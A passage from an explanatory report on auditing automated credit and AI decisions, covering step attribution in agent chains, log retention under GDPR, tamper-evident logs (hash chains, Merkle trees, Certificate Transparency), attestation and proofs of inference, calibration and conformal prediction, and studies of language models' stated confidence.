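A fourth test failed. Salas tried the software, which used a list of required evidence to block incomplete cases, on 30 case files prepared separately from the list. It blocked all 23 incomplete files, but also all seven that reviewers considered complete. The software applied its definition of a complete file correctly, but the definition did not suit files from elsewhere. A lender that bought a ready-made logging product could have the same problem.

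### Which step caused the decision?

Even a complete record of a chain does not identify the step that made the difference. One approach is to change a step, run the later steps again and see whether the outcome moves. Mahale shows how this can go wrong in an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1:

1. The first step is a coin toss that affects nothing.
2. The second step, a retrieval, is also a coin toss, but its result matters.
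3. The third step is another coin toss that affects nothing.
4. The fourth step, a tool call, copies the retrieval's result with 90% probability and otherwise reverses it.

The outcome is the average of the second and fourth results. In a lender's system, the retrieval might fetch a payment history and the tool call might enter it in the application. Suppose both steps produced 1 in the original run, so the outcome was 1. The table shows how much the average outcome changes when an investigator resamples one step.

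| Step drawn again | Later steps use fresh randomness | Later steps reuse the original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the rerun uses new random draws, changing the retrieval makes the outcome 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Changing the first step also lowers the average to 0.5, because the retrieval comes later and is redrawn. The whole effect credited to the first step therefore comes from rerunning the retrieval. Mahale proves that the figures for the two steps are equal on every run of this chain, so no threshold could separate the irrelevant step from the decisive one.

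Reusing the original randomness fixes this. When the investigator changes the first step, the retrieval uses the same coin toss as before and still produces 1, so the outcome does not change. Changing the retrieval itself still lowers the average by 0.5.

The repair fails on about one run in ten, when the tool call originally reversed the retrieval's result. With the same randomness, the tool call will also reverse any new result. If the retrieval produces 1, the tool call produces 0, and vice versa. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval appears to have no effect even though it is the decisive step. With the tool call's result held fixed, drawing the retrieval again would move the average outcome by 0.25. The effect comes out as exactly zero because the two results have equal weight, and this never happened at the other weights Mahale tried. Still, a step can matter even when its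 measured effect is zero, and repeating the calculation will not reveal this.

People may also mean different things by "the step that caused the decision". Mahale compared this method with an earlier one that finds the point at which the outcome was settled. In 60 runs, the earlier method always selected the tool call, while the new one selected the retrieval 52 times. Anyone who reports a cause should therefore say which meaning they used.

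These calculations are possible only if the original log contains what they need. Mahale derives a list of fields, the main ones being:

- an identifier for the whole run, with each step's number, type, inputs and outputs, and the earlier step whose output it used
- the key that generated each random draw, which must depend only on the run, step and repetition, and not on the text so far
- the probabilities from which the model drew each token
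- the model version, software and hardware, and whether batch size can affect the output
- the outside data that each tool read, and when
- whether each tool is safe to run again, which a tool that sends payments is not
- the version of the rule that turns the results into a decision

Logging the random keys takes no extra resources if engineers plan for it, but they cannot add the keys afterwards. Token probabilities take the most resources to log, but they matter because changing one step alters the probabilities at later steps, so the same random number may select a different token. In one simulation with a 32-token vocabulary, reusing the random number reproduced the original choice 41% of the time, compared with 82% for a method that also used the stored probabilities.

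Mahale tested the calculations only on artificial chains and simulated token choices. Mahale also planned to check, on a live regulated system, whether the features that monitoring tools display, such as how long a step took, indicate which steps mattered. No suitable system was available, so Mahale published the plan without running the experiment. No provider has yet tried to log every field on the list.

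### Records split between suppliers

For the refused loan, the bureau might hold the matching record, a software company the model's history, a cloud host the hardware details, and the lender only the score and the decision. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which each supplier holds part of the record and a ticketing system strips out technical details when it forwards a message. After conventional logs had failed, the paper's experiments recovered some, but not all, of the information about what was done and who was responsible.

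When a record is split among companies, Mahale recommends that every company record the same identifier for a run, and that the documentation name who holds each part, unless one company takes responsibility for the whole record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests that a supplier that does not want to share its logs could publish a signed reference to an event, with a few harmless details such as the model version. The lender could then confirm that the event belonged to its own record without seeing the rest of the supplier's log. The reference is of little use once the supplier has deleted the event, so the lender's contract also needs to cover how long the supplier keeps its logs and who may see them.

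### Long retention and data protection law

Logs are most useful in a dispute if they are kept for as long as it might last. Mahale proposes keeping them as long as the technical documentation, which the AI Act requires to be kept for ten years. But a log of loan decisions contains a lot of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask for their data to be erased, although an organisation may refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or it needs them for a legal claim. Mahale mentions this conflict but does not analyse it.

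The lender can partly solve this by keeping some fields longer than others. The model's weights, the cut-off policy and the recalibration method contain nothing about applicants, so the lender could keep them for ten years without much difficulty. It would need a specific reason to keep an individual's entry that long. One such reason is the time limit for legal claims, since keeping the entry until the limit expires protects both the applicant and the lender. The length of the loan would justify keeping a borrower's entry but not a refused applicant's.

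The lender can also reduce what the main log contains. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests storing redacted summaries and hashes there, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data change. Khatchadourian notes that no one can use a hash to explain a changed value unless someone still has the content. If the lender deletes the fuller log, the hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine but cannot restore the missing inputs.

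Hashing does not necessarily make the data anonymous either. The number of missed payments in a year has only a few likely values, so someone could compute the hash of each and see which matched, unless the lender had mixed in a secret value. To check calibration, the lender could delete individual entries and keep only the totals for each range of scores. It could still show that its scores near 16.8% had been too high, but nobody could establish whose missed payment the model had counted.

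## How can an outsider check that a log is complete and unaltered?

The lender writes and stores its own log, so it can change the entries. If the refused applicant sued, an employee could add a loan officer's name to the reviewer field, lower the recorded cut-off or delete the entry. Cryptography lets an outsider detect such changes if someone outside the lender holds a small piece of evidence from before the change. It is much harder to detect that a decision was never logged, or that a fact was already false when the software recorded it.

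### Hash chains

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns data of any length into a 32-byte hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the previous hash:

h₁ = H(start value, entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

The working version of *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* uses a chain of this kind. Suppose the refusal is entry 2 and the lender changes its reviewer field. The entry no longer produces h₂. If the lender replaces h₂ with the new hash, h₃ is wrong, so the lender has to recompute every later hash to hide the change.

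A lender that alters an entry in a hash chain can recompute every later hash in seconds, and the rewritten chain will contain no errors. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that a complete rewrite is detectable only against a hash stored somewhere else. If the lender sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, it can still alter today's entries, but changing anything older will produce a hash that differs from the auditor's copy.

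The outside copy is also needed to detect entries missing from the end of the log. A chain without its last 100 entries is still valid, so replaying it would not reveal the loss, although *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests it would. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes privacy software for screen-sharing assistants, reports that the software's chain check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one.

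In the EU, the lender could have an approved trust service timestamp the hashes. According to *Mandato* (2026), the law then presumes that the hashes are intact.

Changing the secret key after each entry protects old entries against a later break-in. In a scheme that Schneier and Kelsey proposed in 1999, the computer seals each entry with a key, derives the next key from that one by a calculation that nobody can reverse, and deletes the old key. An intruder who steals the current key can forge new entries but not earlier ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) calls this property forward integrity. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that these schemes need careful key management and that a reader has to check the entries in order. The schemes also give little protection against a dishonest lender, which could secretly keep the old keys.

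### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a chain, an applicant would have to work through the later entries too. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The lender hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight, the lender supplies three hashes:

| Applicant already has the hash of | Lender supplies the hash of | Combined hash covers |
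|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entries 3–4 |
| Entries 3–4 | Entries 1–2 | Entries 1–4 |
| Entries 1–4 | Entries 5–8 | Entries 1–8 (the root) |

If the last hash equals the root that the auditor holds, entry 3 is in the log. Each step doubles the number of entries covered, so 20 steps cover 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A proof for a log of a million entries therefore needs at most 20 hashes (640 bytes), and doubling the log adds one more hash.

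The tree also lets an auditor check that the lender has only added entries. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had four entries. The lender supplies the hash that covers entries 5–8, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If the result is the new root, the first four entries have not changed. The hashes the lender supplies are called a consistency proof, and by the formula in *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the proof for a log of a million entries contains at most 21 of them.

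The operator signs each root together with the number of entries and the time, producing a signed tree head. If the operator signs two different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures are evidence that it endorsed conflicting versions of the log.

### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. A certification authority issues certificates that let websites prove their identity. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that website owners can check for certificates they did not request. It protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

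When a log operator accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Anyone with a receipt can later demand proof that the operator kept the promise.

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing one to browsers and the other to website owners. Each tree would pass every check on its own. RFC 9162 does not solve this problem, so it treats each log as a trusted third party. One remedy is a witness, an outside computer that signs a tree head only if that head is consistent with the last one the witness signed. If users accept only tree heads signed by most of the witnesses, an operator cannot get two conflicting versions accepted unless some witness signs both. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that volunteers and other custodians were running 15 dedicated witness devices. Google's public witnesses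 were still in testing in 2026, according to Transparency.dev.

Honest operators also make mistakes. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. In six cases, an operator issued a receipt for a certificate but never added it to the log. Ayer advises operators to sign and store the new tree head before issuing a receipt.

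A hardware fault can end a log. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes a single flipped bit that made one log unusable, without affecting web users. The same kind of fault damaged DigiCert's Nessie2024 log in 2023. The log had to close because a repair would have contradicted tree heads DigiCert had already signed. A lender should therefore keep independent copies and start a new log at regular intervals, so that one fault cannot ruin ten years of records.

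### When does a decision count as recorded?

A lender could also issue a decision and then lose its log entry. Computers usually hold new data in memory before writing them to storage, and a crash erases the memory. If the software sends a refusal before the entry is in storage, the applicant may receive a decision that has no record.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes software built to prevent this. The software counts an entry as durable only after the operating system reports that it has written the entry to storage. It waits for that report before returning the decision, along with a signed receipt that identifies the entry and its place in the sequence. A faster mode returns the decision earlier, with a receipt that marks the entry as not durable. The table shows the effect on performance on one computer running four tasks at once.

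| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decision without a record | Under 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Signed receipt, entry not durable | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed receipt, entry durable | 16 ms | About 240 |

Durable recording is more than 100 times slower, but it still handles 240 decisions a second, or over 20 million a day, and a loan applicant would not notice the 16-millisecond wait. Adding more tasks does not help, because the software writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. With eight tasks, throughput stayed the same and the median wait doubled to 32 milliseconds.

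Beshane tested recovery by giving the software damaged files. When the last entry was incomplete, as can happen after a crash, the software removed it and kept the rest. It did not open logs with a complete but corrupted entry or a gap in the sequence. When a caller repeated a request, the software returned the original decision without creating a second entry. Recovering 100,000 entries took about one second.

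These tests did not include real power cuts, and the guarantee holds only if the storage device has saved the data it reports as saved. The trial also used a simple text-matching rule on one machine instead of an AI model. Beshane is open about such limits, partly because the released code for an earlier version did not reproduce its published performance.

### Missing and false entries

An unbroken sequence of entries does not prove that the lender logged every decision. Certificate Transparency reduces this problem because many browsers reject certificates without receipts from at least two logs, so an authority that skips the logs sells certificates that don't work in those browsers. However, most programs that use address-lookup services do not require logging. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates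 that a Croatian authority, Fina, issued for Cloudflare's address-lookup service without permission. Cloudflare considers itself lucky that Fina logged them anyway.

The case also shows that a public record is useful only if somebody reads it. Fina issued the first certificate in February 2024, but Cloudflare, which sells a service that monitors these logs, learned of the problem from outsiders in September 2025. Its own alerts did not cover certificates of that type.

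A loan refusal takes effect even if the lender doesn't log it. Regulators could copy the browsers' rule by requiring a receipt in every refusal letter, so that an applicant without one would have grounds to complain. An auditor could compare the log with a count that the lender doesn't control. If the credit bureau supplied 10,000 files for loan applications and the log held 9,940 decisions, the lender would have to account for the other 60, some of which may be withdrawn applications.

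False entries are harder to find. If the missed payment belonged to somebody else, the tree would still preserve the false entry m = 1. Witnesses do not examine the content of entries, and Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* treats checking the operator and checking the entries as separate jobs. The distinction matters in court, where faulty records can look authoritative, as they did in Britain's Post Office Horizon cases. But a tamper-evident log does prevent the lender from changing its account later without detection. The entry will still name credit file 7731, so the applicant can ask the bureau whose file that was.

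### Did the stated model run?

The log might also list the wrong model. A replay would probably expose the error for the invented loan model, but replay is impractical if a model is secret, very large or unable to repeat its outputs exactly.

One alternative is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps even the computer's owner from reading or changing the program inside it. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes adding hashes of the input and output and a trusted timestamp to the signed record. An auditor could then confirm, without seeing the model, that the approved model and prompt were loaded and that nobody had changed the answer. The auditor still has to trust the chip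 maker and the security of the chip.

Attestation need not slow the model much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Protected processing reduced output by under 10% on ordinary processors in the main tests and by 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 graphics chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1–3% on newer chips, but 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company.

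A cryptographic proof of inference lets an outsider check a model's output without trusting a chip maker. The operator publishes a commitment, which is a code that fixes the model's parameters, and then proves that this model produced a given output from a given input. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the whole calculation. Much of a language model's work, for example, is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C will almost always fail. Proof systems extend such random checks to the whole model.

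In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called these proofs impractical, citing a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A year later, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems. The table includes a small model from *Jolt Atlas* (2026) and FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes.

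| System | Parameters in the model | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | 250,000 | 14 seconds for one proof on a laptop |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics chip |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion used per token | About 111 tokens per second on one graphics chip |

The speeds of Sable and FlashProve are not directly comparable. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, while FlashProve by default checks only one token, the most probable continuation of a 1,024-token text. But FlashProve, unlike Sable, hides the model's parameters. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a secret model.

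*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that checks only sampled paths through the calculation. It generates proofs in milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. Sampling gives weaker assurance, however, because an error may lie outside the sample.

### What a bank or a hospital can use now

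A bank can afford to keep durable entries, a Merkle tree and signed receipts for every decision, but it also needs someone independent to hold the tree heads. Its supervisor would be a natural choice, and could publish them so that every applicant could check a receipt against the same root. Publishing them would not expose the applicants' data, because the root contains none of the entries.

Personal data need not stay in the log forever. In aiAuthZ, the log's chain covers hashes of the data rather than the data itself, so the operator can erase the data and the chain still passes its check. The software also logs the erasure, so an auditor can distinguish it from tampering.

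A hospital can use the same methods, but it must decide what happens when recording fails. Beshane's software stops if it cannot write an entry, because continuing would leave a gap. A bank can postpone a loan decision until the storage works again, but a hospital cannot stop sorting emergency patients. Its software should continue, mark the receipts as not durable and alert staff to keep a separate record.

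For models rented from a supplier, attestation is the more practical evidence in 2026. It slows the model by only a few percent if engineers configure it well, and the supplier can keep its model secret. The bank or hospital should require attestation in the contract, since it cannot be added after a decision is made.

Full proofs suit disputes and spot checks better than routine use. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an output as to compute it, although Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The larger obstacle is that Sable proves the output of a converted model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, the converted model's most probable token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A bank would therefore have to use the converted model for its real decisions and test its accuracy and calibration again. It could then wait until someone disputed a decision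 before paying for a proof, provided it had kept the inputs and the model.

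## When can a stated probability be trusted?

Cryptography can establish that the lender's model really produced 16.8%. Whether 16.8% was a good estimate of the risk is a statistical question.

### Checking scores against outcomes

Let Y be 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 if the borrower repays. A model is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

The left side is the default rate among borrowers with score p. In the pilot, 12% of the 1,000 borrowers with a score of 16.8% defaulted, but a different 1,000 would have given a slightly different rate. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000), or about one percentage point, so a 95% interval of two standard errors on either side runs from about 10% to 14%. Both the score and the 15% cut-off are above that interval. With 12 defaults among only 100 people, the interval would have run from about 6% to 18%, and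 the lender could not have told whether the score was wrong.

Suppose the pilot also covered four other groups, and that everyone in a group had the same score.

| Score | People | Defaults | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% |
| 16.8% | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% |
| 20% | 200 | 22 | 11.0% |
| 35% | 800 | 216 | 27.0% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the score. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. All five points here lie below it, so the model overstates the risk at every score plotted.

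Statisticians also summarise the errors in a few numbers. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, start with the totals. The lender's scores add up to 638 expected defaults, but only 463 people defaulted. The calibration intercept, here −0.40, is the amount to add to every log-odds to make the totals match. The calibration slope shows whether the scores are spread out too much or too little. If it is below 1, high scores are too high and low scores too low. If it is above 1, the scores are too close to the average. The pilot gives a slope of 1.00, so the lender's only problem is a constant shift. In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues describe a heart-disease model whose scores were both too high overall and too spread out when researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04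 and a slope of 0.63. Even with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the points can lie off the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed rate, weighted by the number of people in each group. For the pilot it is 4.4 percentage points. Real models rarely give many people exactly the same score, so analysts sort similar scores into bins, and the result depends on how they choose the bins. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have scores of 10% and 20%, and both default at 15%. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is five points. If they share a bin, the ECE is zero because the average score and the default rate are both 15%.

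A published expected calibration error (ECE) means little without the number of cases and the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for rain forecasts in Niger with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the diagrams differed drastically. Chance also inflates ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 12% would differ from the observed rate by an average of 0.8 percentage points in a group of 1,000 cases and 2.6 points in a group of 100. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that no method can estimate this kind of error reliably from a finite sample without further assumptions.

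### Calibrated and useless

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For the 1,000 people with scores of 16.8%, it is 0.12 × (1 − 0.168)² + 0.88 × 0.168² = 0.1079. If the model had given them 12%, the Brier score would have been 0.1056. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means a model gets its best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

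It also divides into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the score and the observed rate. Resolution measures how far the groups' default rates are from the overall rate of 11.6%. Uncertainty is 0.116 × 0.884, which depends on the borrowers, not the model. The table gives rounded figures for the pilot.

| Model | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
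|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's model | 0.0025 | 0.0069 | 0.1024 | 0.0980 |
| Same groups, each given its observed rate | 0 | 0.0069 | 0.1024 | 0.0954 |
| Everyone given 11.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.1024 | 0.1024 |

The model that gives everyone 11.6% is perfectly calibrated on these data, but using it would mean approving every applicant, including the group in which 27% default. Its Brier score is also worse than that of the lender's miscalibrated model. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) found the same thing on real data, where the model that predicted the average rate for everyone ranked best of 21 on a calibration index.

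The division is exact here because everyone in a group has the same score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that when scores are continuous, the division is exact only for the binned scores. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan avoid arbitrary bins by correcting the scores and then measuring how much the Brier score improves.

### Correcting the scores

Recalibration converts a model's scores into better-calibrated ones without changing the model, using outcomes that were not used to train it. Platt scaling replaces the log-odds z with a + bz and chooses a and b to fit those outcomes. For the pilot, a is −0.4 and b is 1, so the applicant's log-odds fall from −1.6 to −2.0, a probability of 11.9%. The lender would make the same decisions if it kept the old scores and raised the cut-off to 20.8%, the old score that corresponds to a corrected 15%.

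Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. The pilot data break this assumption once, because the 20% group defaulted slightly less often than the 16.8% group. The method merges neighbouring groups that are out of order. Together these two had 142 defaults among 1,200 people, so everyone in both gets 11.8%. Platt scaling would give the 20% group 14.4%. Isotonic regression can follow errors of any shape, but here it erases a distinction the model made, on the evidence of only 200 people.

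Neither method always helps. In nearly 2,000 experiments for *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) found that smooth corrections did better than those that sort scores into bins. Manokhin and Grønhaug measured log-loss, another strictly proper score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Platt scaling reduced it by almost 10% on average but improved it in only half of the cases, and some of the strongest models got worse. Part of the harm may arise because the model can't learn from the data set aside for the correction. A lender should therefore test the corrected scores on outcomes from outside the pilot, since the correction was fitted to the pilot's data.

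### Errors within groups

Suppose the 1,000 people with scores of 16.8% were 800 existing customers, of whom 80 (10%) defaulted, and 200 new customers, of whom 40 (20%) defaulted. A lender that used the corrected score of about 12% for both groups would approve new customers whose risk appears to be well above its cut-off. The estimate for new customers is less certain because there are only 200 of them. Its 95% interval runs from 14.5% to 25.5%, which just includes the cut-off.

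Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea. Developers can define the groups by a type of rule, such as any combination of two facts about an applicant, instead of listing them one by one. A learning program searches for a group whose scores are wrong, then the developers correct those scores and repeat the search until no error above a set tolerance remains. The paper reports that the model loses almost no accuracy in the process.

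Calibration within a chosen collection of groups does not guarantee calibration for other groups, and small groups may contain too few outcomes to reveal an error. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) reports that the computation becomes impractical for predictions with more than a few possible outcomes, although a model of loan default has only two. Calibration within groups also does not make their error rates equal, and generally cannot when their default rates differ.

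### What is this applicant's own probability?

The refused applicant is a new customer and has held the same job for four years. Suppose that 9% of people with the same score and four years in their job defaulted. The applicant then belongs to three groups, with default rates of 12%, 20% and 9%. All three figures can be correct, but the 20% rate supports refusal and the other two support approval. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

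Choosing the narrowest group that has enough data does not settle which group to use, because a group can be narrowed in different ways. For example, neither "new customers" nor "people with four years in their job" contains the other. Combining them leaves fewer people, and adding more facts eventually leaves only the applicant, who has no default rate. In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues call it "utopic" to aim for correct risks for every combination of inputs. Even a model that achieved this would be correct only relative to its inputs, and another fact, such as a partner's income, would change the figure again.

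*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates miscalibration from the information a model loses by treating different people alike. Recalibration can remove the miscalibration but not restore the lost information. Some philosophers conclude that a single person has no probability apart from a choice of group. A lender need not settle that dispute, but to be accurate, it should say "of people with your score, about 12% defaulted" rather than "you have a 12% chance of defaulting". It must also be able to defend its choice of inputs, since they determine the group.

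### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes instead of a single probability, and it guarantees how often the set will include the true outcome. Suppose the lender wants sets that include the true outcome at least 80% of the time, and has outcomes from nine past borrowers that were not used to train the model.

1. For each borrower, the lender computes a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Eight borrowers repaid, and the model had given them default probabilities of 3%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Their surprise scores are 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.40. One borrower defaulted after a prediction of 25%, a surprise of 0.75.
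2. The lender computes (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8 and takes the eighth-smallest surprise score, 0.40, as its limit. If the result were not a whole number, it would round up.
3. For the new applicant, it tests each possible outcome. With a default probability of 16.8%, repayment would have a surprise of 0.168, which is within the limit. Default would have a surprise of 0.832, which is not.
4. The prediction set therefore contains only "repay".

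The method works even if the model is badly calibrated. If the new applicant is no different in kind from the nine past borrowers, the applicant's surprise score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten scores. It falls within the limit at eight of those ten ranks.

The guarantee is that, averaged over many applicants and many possible samples of past borrowers, at least 80% of the sets contain the true outcome. It doesn't mean that this applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, and it can hold even when the sets miss the true outcome for everyone who matters most. In the example, the limit covers all eight people who repaid and misses the only one who defaulted. If 88% of applicants repay, a lender could meet its 80% target by predicting "repay" for everyone, without identifying a single defaulter.

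The lender can set separate limits for people who repay and people who default, which gives a guarantee for each group. An 80% guarantee for defaulters requires at least four past defaulters. With fewer, the lender would have to include "default" in every set. It can also set limits for other known groups, such as new customers, if it has enough outcomes for them. But no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual without stronger assumptions. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026), which proposes ways to check how coverage varies between cases, therefore treats ECE as a way to compare methods, not certify them.

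### When the population changes

Calibration is measured on past cases and may not hold for new ones. In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues list reasons for this, including differences in disease rates between hospitals and changes over time in treatment and in which patients doctors refer. In credit, if a recession doubled the odds of default, the applicant's group would default at about 21% instead of 12%. The corrected score would be much too low, and the original refusal would be right.

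Conformal prediction would not protect the lender, because new applicants would no longer resemble past borrowers. Monitoring would help, but slowly, because if a default takes a year to appear, the newest evidence about calibration comes from people who applied at least a year ago.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Without the pilot, the lender would have refused everyone with a score above 15% and would know the outcomes of only the 5% and 10% groups. Using the pilot's figures for those two groups, it could extend the pattern to a score of 16.8% and get an estimate of 11.9%, which happens to be right. But the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 18%, too wide to show whether the applicant belonged above or below the cut-off. The interval is also valid only if the same pattern continues among people the lender has never accepted.

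A stated probability is also hard to check when only some applicants are approved. Suppose loan officers had approved 400 of the 1,000 people with scores of 16.8%, and 40 of those 400 defaulted. The officers may have picked the safer applicants, so the 10% default rate among those approved is weak evidence about the other 600. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the 600 would have defaulted, to 64%, if all of them would have. Statistical methods can narrow this range only by assuming something about how the officers chose.

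A better remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants above the cut-off. Some of those loans will lose money, but the lender can limit these losses by sampling mostly from scores just above the cut-off, where the evidence is also most likely to change a decision.

### Testing a new version of the model

A lender that replaces its model needs to know whether the new version makes more mistakes. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proposes a test, DISCERN, based on the fact that only cases the two versions decide differently can make their error counts differ. If the versions disagree on 0.5% of applications, their error rates differ by at most 0.5 percentage points, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

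The lender first runs both versions on the same applications and estimates how often they disagree. If the upper limit of that estimate is below the tolerance, for example one percentage point, the new version passes the test without any outcome data. Otherwise, the lender obtains the outcomes of a random sample of the disagreements and estimates the difference in error rates, giving more weight to cases that were less likely to be sampled. The statistical limits remain valid however often the lender checks the results, so it can stop as soon as the results are clear.

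Balachandran tested the method on text, image and document classifiers and on small language models. In the main tests, the 95% limits excluded the true difference in one of 4,290 runs. The test detected 98.6% of updates that lowered accuracy by at least two points and raised no false alarms. At a tolerance of one point, it certified 56% of the harmless updates without needing any outcomes. Certifying harmless updates with more frequent disagreements took a median of 327 outcomes, compared with 2,906 when the outcomes came from all cases.

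The guarantee does not cover calibration, which is its main gap for credit. An update that halved every probability below 15% would change no decisions at that cut-off, and the test would certify it even if the new probabilities were badly wrong. Balachandran offers an extension that measures how far the scores move instead of how often the decisions differ, but the main experiments do not test it. The guarantee also applies to average errors, so the lender must name in advance any groups it wants to check separately. When the incoming cases changed in sudden bursts, the limits failed in 15.9% of runs instead of the intended 5%, and restarting the test at regular intervals reduced this to 6.5%.

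The second stage also needs outcomes for applicants whom one of the versions would refuse, so the lender would have to approve a random share of them.

### How sure are language models?

A language model can state its confidence in an answer, and researchers can check that confidence in the same way as a credit score. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the true age. The researchers checked these probabilities against official life tables. In the hardest version, the models gave a 34% chance of success when the true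 chance was about 10%.

Results from 2026 differ widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access, but five models did worse than random guessing.

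Three other studies tested newer OpenAI models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined AI agents that answer questions. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, used medical examination questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model to choose open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and then to try them.

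| Study | Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 98% | About 82% |
| Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho | GPT-6 Sol | 97.3% | 82.7% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

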